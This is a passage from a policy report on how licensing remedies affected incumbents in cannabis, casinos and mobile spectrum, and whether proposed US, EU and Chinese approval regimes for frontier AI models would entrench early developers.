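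New York may have reduced the incumbents' share more than any other state, at least in retail. Its limit on the number of shops probably contributed more than the one-year delay, since the medical companies' shops outsold the others soon after they opened.

Minnesota also meant to favour newcomers. Its 2023 law gave advantages to veterans, residents of poor areas and people with cannabis convictions, and the state planned an early lottery for these groups. Rejected applicants sued, and a judge stopped the lottery in November 2024. The state then cancelled it and moved applicants from the favoured groups into the general process.

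The medical companies then opened first. Two of them, Vireo Health and Green Thumb Industries, had contracts to supply patients that ran out in March 2025, and the state needed them to continue. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Cannabis business owners fume as medical dispensaries jump first into recreational market* (2025) reported that the extended contracts let them repackage up to a third of their medical stock for adults who were not patients, once they had their new licences. Both companies denied threatening to leave. A lawmaker who asked not to be named said they had warned officials that legalisation would drive them out of business unless they could enter the new market.

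Minnesota's medical companies began selling to all adults in September 2025, more than two years after legalisation. Dabney (2025), in *Minnesota’s recreational weed rollout leaves small businesses behind*, counted 27 open shops a week or so later. The medical companies ran 15, Native American tribes ran 11, and only one was independent. Dabney was trying to start a cannabis business and had reason to complain, but the count is consistent with the *Star Tribune*'s reporting. The state had issued 42 licences out of 1,391 preliminary approvals, and many of the new licensees had nothing to sell because no independent grower had harvested yet. Mark Eide, who owns a shop near one of Vireo's in Minneapolis, told the *Star Tribune* that he had gone from 10 to 15 customers a day to one or two.

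Senator Lindsey Port, who co-wrote the law, defended the agreements as a way to start the market quickly. This is reasonable, because shelves would otherwise have been emptier. The law also limits the medical companies' growing space for the new market to half of what they used for medical cannabis in the previous year. If the state keeps that limit as the independent growers expand, the companies' early lead may shrink. The September 2025 counts are too early to show whether it will.

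### Charging for conversion

Maryland let its medical cannabis companies start at once but charged them a fee. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Article* on alcoholic beverages and cannabis, growers and processors owed 10% of their 2022 revenue and dispensaries 8%, with a minimum of $100,000 and a maximum of $2 million. They could pay in instalments until January 2025. The maximum favoured the largest firms, since a grower with $60 million in revenue owed only 3.3%.

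Cannabis Business Times reported that 94 of Maryland's roughly 100 dispensaries had paid to convert by the first day of adult sales, 1 July 2023. Maryland sold over $1.1 billion of cannabis in the first year of adult sales, including medical sales, according to Fox 5 DC's *Maryland's marijuana sales surpass $1.1 billion in first year*. That is about seven times what New York's new shops sold in their first year, though Maryland has less than a third of New York's population.

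The fee was small compared with the extra sales it allowed. The Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026) reports retail sales of $511 million in 2022 and $1,119 million in 2024. Across 100 dispensaries, sales averaged $5.1 million in 2022, which implies a fee of about $410,000. By 2024, average annual sales were about $6 million higher. If a fifth of the extra revenue was profit, the average dispensary earned the fee back in about four months. The state could also return the whole fee as a grant to companies that formed partnerships with equity licensees, according to the Marijuana Policy Project's *Maryland cannabis regulation laws HB 556 and SB 516 detailed summary*. Capital News Service's *Maryland adult use cannabis sales expected to yield over 100 million* (2024) reports that 14 medical licensees got help paying the fee.

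The average price of a gram rose 22%, from $7.90 in 2022 to $9.64 in 2024, then fell to $8.57 in 2025. The fee probably did not cause the increase, because it was based on past revenue and raising prices would not have reduced it. A more likely cause is that demand had roughly doubled while the number of suppliers hardly changed. If so, customers paid for the incumbents' head start through higher prices, and the fee passed some of that money to the state.

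Maryland reserved its next round for equity applicants and held lotteries in 2024, which led to 205 conditional licences after litigation. By July 2026 only 17 of 83 equity dispensaries were open, against 99 others (Hammann, *Social equity licensed dispensaries in Maryland are finally starting to open*, 2026). Newcomers had 15% of the shops three years after adult sales began, though the number of open equity dispensaries had doubled since January. Owners blame the slow openings on zoning, reluctant landlords and a rule that equity applicants must own 65% of the business, which makes it hard to attract investors. The state has since lowered this to 55% (Maryland Cannabis Administration, *MCA 2026 Legislative Updates*, 2026). As of January 2026 it had no date for another round.

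Maryland's other rules may matter more than its fee. No company may own more than one grower, one processor and four dispensaries, so the incumbents can't simply buy up the newcomers. In a study for the state's regulator, *Maryland Cannabis Industry Sustainability and Strategic Growth Report*, Fox, Cunningham and Mallison (2026) also note that small growers and processors may apply for a full-sized licence after two years in business, which Illinois craft growers can't do. They still expect the converted firms to be in a stronger position than newcomers.

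### Expiry and a new tender

Letting every licence expire is, in theory, the most drastic remedy. Macau, the Chinese territory that is the world's largest casino market, did this in 2022. A new law kept the limit at six casino companies and halved the licence term to ten years. Seven companies bid, and in November the government chose all six incumbents and rejected the only newcomer, Genting.

When the licences ended, the casino floors reverted to the government, but the old licensees still owned the hotels around them. As a newcomer, Genting would have had to build its own resort while thousands of casino workers waited for jobs. The government wanted stable employment, so keeping the incumbents was much safer. Newcomers would face the same problem in most industries with large buildings.

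The threat of losing their licences made the incumbents promise more. They committed about US$15 billion over ten years, over 90% of it for attractions other than gambling and for bringing in foreign visitors. The government also redistributed gaming tables, whose total number it caps. MGM went from 552 tables to 750, and its market share rose from under 10% in 2019 to about 15% in 2023. Other changes also helped MGM, such as the collapse of the agent business that used to bring in high-stakes gamblers. But although the tender admitted no new operators, it evidently moved market share between incumbents by changing how many tables each could run.

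Macau's earlier round had a much larger effect. Stanley Ho's company had a casino monopoly from 1962 until the government opened the market in 2002. By 2019 its successor, SJM, had only about 14% of the market. SJM began with every casino in the city and decades of experience, but its new rivals could build huge resorts on newly reclaimed land.

An incumbent can also keep its customers after losing a tender. Sweden refused a 3G licence to Telia, its former telephone monopoly, in December 2000. Telia then formed a joint venture with Tele2, one of the winners, to build and share a network, and remained the country's largest mobile operator.

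### What the remedies changed and what they cost

| Remedy | Effect on who holds licences | Effect on market share | Cost to customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserved 3G licence, Britain | One newcomer, until 2025 | Newcomer reached 11–15% | No clear cost |
| Set-aside, Canada | Several newcomers, one of them now large | Incumbents lost perhaps ten points in 15 years | Some spectrum unused for years |
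| C block, United States | Many newcomers, most of which sold or failed | Small, apart from MetroPCS | NextWave's spectrum mostly unused for about eight years |
| Spectrum cap, United States | At least four owners in each area | Concentration rose after it ended | None measured |
| Staged portability, South Korea | None | Leader lost about three points | No clear cost |
| Newcomers first, New York | Mostly newcomers | Medical companies' shops have at most about an eighth of sales | About 40 shops after one year |
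| Newcomers first, Minnesota | Many newcomers on paper | None at first | Over two years' wait for most shops |
| Conversion fee, Maryland | None | None visible | Quick start, but prices 22% higher by 2024 |
| Expiry and tender, Macau | None | Some movement between incumbents | No clear cost |

Reserved licences changed market shares only where the newcomer had outside funding. Hutchison, Iliad and Quebecor all had other businesses that could pay for years of losses, and most of the firms without such funding sold out or never opened. This is a problem for cannabis programmes, which reserve licences for people chosen partly because they have had little access to capital.

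Limits on the size of incumbents worked more reliably, as in New York's shops and, while it lasted, the American spectrum cap. The drawback is that customers might have liked more of the medical companies' shops in New York, which sell more than anybody else's. Delaying the incumbents' entry was the worst remedy for customers. New York could have kept the three-shop limit and still let the medical companies open on the first day, which would probably have left them with a modest share of the market and given the unlicensed shops less time to grow.

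## Approval of frontier AI models: what exists and what is proposed

China has required approval of public chatbots since August 2023. The United States has no licensing law for AI, but since June 2026 its government has in practice decided when the most capable models may go on sale. Several members of Congress want to put some form of approval into law. None of these systems or bills seems to cap the number of developers. They differ in what needs approval, who tests the models, how long a developer waits and who is exempt.

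Most of these schemes also approve individual models rather than firms. An Illinois cultivation licence lets its holder grow cannabis for years, but a frontier developer replaces its best model every few months and then has to go through review again.

### How licensing got onto the agenda

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He wrote soon afterwards that regulators should leave models below that level alone, and that open-source projects and small start-ups were important.

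That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a plan for an independent licensing body. A later bill from another group of senators, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In autumn 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have made developers above a threshold of computing power submit their models to an Energy Department programme for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress passed none of these proposals.

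By then OpenAI had changed its position. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wider shift, in which the federal government opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI and international meetings turned from safety to investment and adoption. OpenAI had more strong rivals in 2025 than in 2023, so it would have had more reason to ask for licensing in 2025 if its main aim had been to keep others out. The reversal looks more like a response to a new administration.

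### Government control without a licensing law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with an unusual ability to hack computer systems. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is the fullest account. It comes from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank hostile to the administration, but most of the events it relies on are easy to check.

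American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. A company that sells to anyone with a credit card can't easily screen its users by nationality. This is probably why the controls ended all public access rather than just sales abroad.

OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of "trusted partners", whose names it shared with the government. Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The delay was 12 days, far shorter than the three years that Illinois growers had without craft competitors.

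Anthropic was hit harder, because it lost models that customers were already using. Fable was publicly available again by November, when Anthropic released a new version, but no public figures seem to show how many customers moved to OpenAI or Google in the meantime. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public that month. So the interruption did no obvious lasting damage, although a share price mostly reflects what investors expect of future models. Weekly sales for the three companies before, during and after the controls would be a much better test, since Anthropic didn't choose when it had to stop.

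The episode doesn't clearly favour early firms. Anthropic was as established as any frontier developer but fared worse than OpenAI. Since February the Defense Department had been trying to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk", so the controls may stem partly from that dispute as well as from Mythos's hacking ability. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. Its main worry is that a president could use discretion to hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through. In that case a firm's standing with the White House would matter more than when it entered the market.

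The customers who got GPT-5.6 early also had a 12-day head start over competitors who had to wait. Licensing in other industries rarely gave some buyers an advantage over others. Twelve days will not matter to most businesses, but the Center for American Progress points out that the government could, for example, count one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

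In early August the administration finished the review framework that the June order called for but did not publish it. The framework reportedly covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in use. That threshold rises as the leading models improve, so a newcomer one generation behind would be exempt until it caught up. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two sources are not independent. But five Democratic senators made the same complaint in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), calling the oversight unpredictable and the standards opaque.

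This kind of secrecy probably helps companies that have already been through a review. They have some idea of what officials look for, while a first-time applicant can't prepare for tests it has never seen.

In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). According to Hashim and colleagues, it then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

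### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace this improvised system. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

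| System | What needs approval | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US practice since June 2026 | Each leading model, informally | The government, by unpublished standards | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model, before release | Independent verification organisations | New Commerce regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | The verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | New Commerce regulator |
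| SAFE AI Act | No separate licence, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary |

Hashim and colleagues describe only the MONITOR Act, of the three, as full licensing. The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto matters most when the regulator is slow. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the regulator has two teams that each take six weeks to review a model. The teams can review about 17 of the 20 models each year. If models need approval, the backlog grows by about three a year and some releases are delayed. If the government must act to stop a release, unreviewed models may be released.

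The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties and an emergency power to halt models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, by which time the leading models would have changed several times.

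The draft's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast developers' models grow in capability or what goes into developing them. It is the closest provision in any of the bills to the canopy limits on cannabis growers, and its effect on newcomers would depend on which kind of limit CAISI chose. If one developer's models score 100 on some measure of capability, another's score 50, and both improve by a permitted 20% a year, the scores after four years would be about 207 and 104, with the follower still at half the leader's level. A fixed ceiling on computing power for everyone would let the follower catch up. CAISI could also set looser limits for smaller developers.

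Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce all three again. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican among its sponsors.

### Thresholds and exemptions in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Whether a developer would face the heavier duties depends on its size over the previous 36 months.

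| Class | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A developer must meet both tests to fall into a class. A start-up that has raised $12 billion and spent it on training a frontier model, but has sold nothing yet, is neither large nor very large, so it would be exempt from the published plan, the annual audit and the assessment. This is the reverse of grandfathering, because the firms that arrived first have the most duties. It also leaves a safety gap, because having no customers does not make a model less dangerous.

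Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a June draft would have excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less from the basic definition of a frontier developer. The July text moved the revenue test to the definition of a large developer, so a start-up with no revenue can now count as a frontier developer, though not as a large one.

Newcomers get less time, however. A large developer must publish its plan within a year of the law's enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. Today's large developers would have a year, while a firm that first qualified in 2030 would have 90 days. This seems a small handicap, because the later firm can anticipate the requirement and read its rivals' published plans.

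The regulator may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the text does not let it lower them. Yet it must take into account improvements in algorithms, which let developers build the same capability with less computing. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2029 is as dangerous as a 10²⁶ model is now, the regulator could not bring it under the rules. This limit would tend to help smaller developers and later entrants.

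The July bill licenses only the verification organisations. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit an adequate testing plan. It loses the licence if technology makes its methods obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned of the fault and the developer ignored it. These revocation rules would make it hard for the first verifiers to entrench themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the regulator would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing and overseeing verifiers.

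The bill moved quickly for Congress. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July with four more members from both parties, seven weeks after the discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Hashim and colleagues report that the version Trahan outlined in November adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. Like the other bills, it leaves states free to go further. California may do so, since a report for its governor in November recommended that the state be able to limit self-improving AI and order emergency shutdowns.

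### Who would write the tests

Developers have also drafted rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint under which the government would evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan because the evaluation could not block a model, and a developer could release it once a deadline had passed. The requirement would therefore ensure testing only if CAISI had enough staff to evaluate every model before its deadline. In the example above, the three models that the two teams could not evaluate each year would be released untested.

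The same critique objects to building a private industry of assessors from nothing, because with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. This is reasonable, though it depends on the government paying enough to hire people the developers also want.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. The bill would override some state laws and would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Safety advocates raised a similar objection, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety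 bill after a safety backlash*.

Anthropic, an early firm, was plainly trying to shape the rules here, but the draft would make release easier for newcomers as well as for Anthropic, which is not what Stigler's theory of entry control would suggest. The political pressure has also come from more than one side. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that combined a legal duty of care and a power to block models with something companies generally want, an override of state laws.

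The industry could also run a standards body under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Much would depend on who had a vote. FINRA's member firms elect some of its governors, with small firms filling three seats, medium-sized firms one and large firms three. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it.

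An AI body could copy the outside majority, but reserving seats for small firms would be harder because there are so few frontier developers. If five companies each had one vote, any three could set a test that a sixth company, with no vote, would have to pass. The FRONTIER Act tries to keep developers out of the decisions by barring an auditor and the developer it audits from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do with their accountants.

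Some proposals would not require approval and would apply only after release. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) favoured independent monitors inside every AI company and welcomed the biggest companies' requests for regulation.

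The European Union doesn't require approval either. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and the Commission can restrict the model later. The rules began in August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. This grandfathering does little for a developer that replaces its models often, because the new ones have to comply at once.

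### China's batches

China has been approving generative AI services for longer than any other country, and its record is easier to compare with mobile telephony because the government approved services in successive batches. Its rules took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies that want to offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must assess the services' safety and register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Companies that use AI only for research or internal work are exempt.

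The first approvals came within weeks, and on 31 August Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax opened their chatbots to the public. Chinese media counted 11 approved firms in all, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By the end of January 2024 the regulator had approved more than 40 models in four batches. The total reached 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, so China has not used approval to limit the number of services.

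The tests are also public, unlike the American ones, so a newcomer can read the requirements. A standard from February 2024 requires companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to check a sample of 1,000 answers, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Many of the forbidden topics are political, so passing shows obedience to the censors as much as safety.

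The first approved firms have had mixed results. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had more monthly users than any other in China by autumn 2025. Baidu, the best known of the first group, charged for its better models until early 2025, then made them free as it lost ground. Baichuan narrowed its focus to medical AI. The Center for American Progress names two Chinese frontier developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and neither was in the first batch. Moonshot opened its chatbot in October 2023, and DeepSeek released its first model that November.

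Doubao's lead probably owes more to ByteDance than to its approval date, since the company could advertise the chatbot to the hundreds of millions of people who use its video app. The head start was also short. The second batch was approved about two months later, when hardly anyone had chosen a chatbot. According to official figures, the number of generative AI users in China rose from 249 million at the end of 2024, less than a fifth of the population, to 515 million six months later. By the end of 2024, 302 services had already been approved, so most users had hundreds to choose from when they started, unlike Europeans who bought their first mobile phone before the third operator had opened.

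## Does the record of other industries carry over to frontier AI?

Early approval gave Chinese chatbot companies little protection, but American licensing could turn out differently. Supporters and opponents of licensing both cite older industries, though the comparison holds much better for some of the ways early licensees benefit than for others.

### The argument over licensing

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argued against AI licences in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Broadcast licences were meant to prevent interference and to bring diverse voices, competition and fairness, but in his account the industry got the last three conditions weakened or removed. He expects the same to happen with an AI licence, which would give its holders economic power and then political power. He favours a new agency with standards for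 everyone who offers AI, instead of permits for a few large developers.

Conservative critics agree about the danger of entrenchment but mostly want less regulation. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* responded to Sam Altman's 2023 licensing proposal by arguing that a good start-up would stay small to avoid the costs of a licence. Bolt's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) similarly opposed outside audits and limits on the pace of development, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI can bear them more easily than their challengers can.

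Supporters of licensing start from the size of the possible harm. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues argued that models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that copies spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and enforcement powers that might include licences. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

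Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described how a government could license the data centre, the training of the model, its release, or all three, with conditions such as protection against theft and testing during training. He also warned that overbroad rules could lock in a handful of companies. Wheeler agrees about that risk, but they differ on whether a government can keep the rules sound once licence holders start lobbying, and on whether the harms from frontier AI are severe enough to justify trying.

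Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding, yet its training almost certainly used too little computing power to fall under SB 1047, a California bill from the same year. They don't say what the covered companies should have to do, so a spending threshold could be combined with a licence.

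Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government license several competing private certifiers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. In August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill along these lines, SB 813, sponsored by Fathom (2026), a non-profit where Ball had been a fellow. The bill then went to the governor, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*.

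### What the AI companies have lobbied for

Large AI companies disagreed about licensing in 2023, although Altman's request for it that year is usually cited as evidence that AI companies want licences as a barrier to newcomers. Axios (2023) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, supported licensing and suggested computing power as a temporary threshold, while Google and IBM preferred to leave AI to existing agencies. Google could have met licence conditions as easily as Microsoft, so it was giving up a possible barrier.

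OpenAI also sought lighter rules elsewhere. Time magazine reported in 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

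Campaign money has followed a similar split. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the political group Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Anthropic's donation would fit Stigler's theory if the rules it favours kept newcomers out, but the larger sum went to the side that wants fewer rules.

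By September 2026 the companies' leaders had moved closer together. According to Bolt, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the labs and limits on how fast capabilities advance, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Bolt infers a commercial motive but gives no evidence for it. The proposal would affect competitors the same way whatever the motive.

AI companies also draft proposed rules themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 described the override of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds or assessors. Eight days later Anthropic published its own framework, modelled on aviation regulation. According to R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, AI incumbents often write regulation, while Ball thought in 2025 that technology companies had rarely lobbied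 for barriers against competitors. (He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.) Both could be right, because overriding state laws helps every developer and may help small ones most, since they have less revenue to cover the cost of following many sets of rules.

There is good evidence that AI companies try to shape the rules, but little that they have tried to keep newcomers out. This falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The evidence is also early, since AI companies in the United States have no formal licence to defend yet. Iowa's casinos likewise had no need to campaign for a moratorium until someone proposed a rival casino.

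### Scarcity without a cap

The older licences were valuable mainly because there were few of them. Wheeler points out that AI algorithms are not scarce in the way that airwaves are. Even the strictest bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, doesn't appear to cap the number of developers. It would require labs to get permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before working on "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

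If the number of licences isn't capped, two of the mechanisms in the older industries largely disappear. An incumbent can't keep a rival out by buying the last licence, as Penn National did with satellite casinos, because there is no last licence. Licence holders also have no scarce permit to sell at a high price to a buyer who will then oppose the next round of licensing, as in Tullock's trap. Approval of a model is worth little a year later, when better models have replaced it.

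Review capacity could still be scarce. If established developers submit more models than the regulator can review, a newcomer with a single model has to wait behind its competitors' models, even if no competitor intended to delay it. The regulator could prevent this by reviewing one model from each developer before reviewing a second from any of them.

Licences for data centres would be closer to the old kind, because they last for years and belong to a firm. Smith suggests that Microsoft might need one for the centres where OpenAI trains its models. A start-up without a data centre would then have to rent from a licensed owner, most obviously Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which also sell AI. American cellular companies were in this position when they depended on the telephone companies to connect their calls. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers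 from picking the winners*, see a similar conflict where model providers compete with the applications built on their models, and would ban unjust discrimination in price, speed and quality.

### How far behind a review leaves a rival

How a review affects the head start depends mostly on who has to wait. In an illustrative case, a leading developer finishes a model in month 0, and a rival finishes an equally good one four months later.

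| Rule | Leader releases | Rival releases | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Every model waits 60 days | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| Only new firms need a six-month certification | Month 0 | Month 10 | 10 months |
| Every model waits 60 days, and the rival learns from the leader's released model | Month 2 | Month 8 | 6 months |

The rival stays four months behind if every firm has to wait for certification, but the gap grows to ten months if only new firms need it. This assumes the rival can't apply until its model is finished. If it could get certified during training, certification might add no delay.

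The usual argument for equal treatment doesn't cover the case in the last row. Some rivals learn by studying the leader's product, which they can't do before its release. Such a rival would start in month 2, finish in month 6 and then wait its own 60 days, so a rule that treats everyone alike would still put it two months further behind.

A ten-month gap is much worse than a four-month gap if models are replaced quickly. Suppose the leader releases a better model every six months. A rival four months behind matches the leader's best model for two months out of every six, while a rival ten months behind never does, because the leader releases a better model before the rival can match the previous one.

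How much a delay harms a new rival depends on its customers. People who use a chatbot can try another one the same day, much as cannabis buyers can change brands. Businesses that build software on a model are more like mobile phone customers with contracts, and the R Street article reports that these businesses complain of high switching costs. A delay for newcomers should therefore do more lasting damage in the business market.

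Zucker found that later drugs waited longer for approval than earlier ones, but Ariel Dora Stern found the reverse for medical devices. According to the summary of Stern's result in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, the first device of its kind waits about 34% longer than the first follower, partly because regulators can publish guidance once they have reviewed the pioneer. Either pattern could hold for frontier AI. The first model with a new ability will probably get the most scrutiny, but that review will help followers only if the regulator publishes what it learned.

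### What a review costs

A review that costs the same for every model burdens the smallest developers most. For example, a $10 million review adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $20 million one. Illinois craft growers had the same problem with the cost of their vaults and transport bays.

A common reply is that newcomers are kept out by the cost of computing rather than by the review, since anyone who can raise $1 billion to train a model can raise another $10 million. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, also expect the rising cost of training to leave a few dominant firms, although they note that more efficient methods could bring in smaller ones. The market also became concentrated without any licences. Ramzanali and Wheeler name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well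 Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, trace much of the problem to neighbouring markets that Congress never regulated, such as cloud computing, search and app stores.

This is a good reply for today's largest models, but it gets weaker as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Ball estimated in 2025 that any capability becomes roughly ten times cheaper within about a year. On that estimate, matching a $1 billion model would cost $100 million a year later and $10 million the year after, so the same $10 million review would go from 1% of the cost to 10% and then 100%. If the threshold for review stays at a fixed level of capability or computing power, it will soon apply to firms for which the review is the main expense.

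The reply also assumes that only the higher of the two barriers matters. Investors who pay for computing can't decide whether a government will approve the resulting model. A newcomer that needs $1 billion may fail to raise it if there is a one-in-five chance that officials will block or delay its model, while an established company can spread that risk across several products.

Exempting smaller developers solves most of the cost problem. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger, a firm that spent just over that amount on research and released four models a year would pay $40 million a year for reviews at $10 million each, or 4% of its research spending. That seems too little to make a successful start-up stay small to avoid review, which is what Americans for Prosperity feared. But the same exemption would let a firm spending $900 million a year release a dangerous model unreviewed,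 so the best threshold for competition may not be the best one for safety.

### Who writes the tests, and who applies them

Early firms may gain more from influencing the tests than from the cost of the tests to newcomers. Regulators have to learn from somebody what a dangerous model looks like, and Smith notes that the expertise is concentrated in companies and universities. Ball likewise argues that regulatory capture can happen without corruption in complex technical fields, because officials find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate. If the first three developers help design a test around their existing safety methods, a newcomer with a different but equally safe method may have to adopt theirs or spend months proving that its own works.

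This carries over well from older industries, and AI may be more exposed to it. An official can measure a casino's revenue or a farm's floor space without much help, but AI is harder to assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still very difficult to build tests that measure what they are supposed to. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, asks who would set the criteria for testing models that labs use internally, and who would decide that a model is safe enough.

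Ball would let certifiers compete so that no single body controls the tests. To keep them independent, he suggests limiting the share of their staff who come from industry and barring recent industry employees from their boards. Developers could choose the most lenient certifier, so under his proposal, if the government revoked a certifier's licence, every developer that used it would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong.

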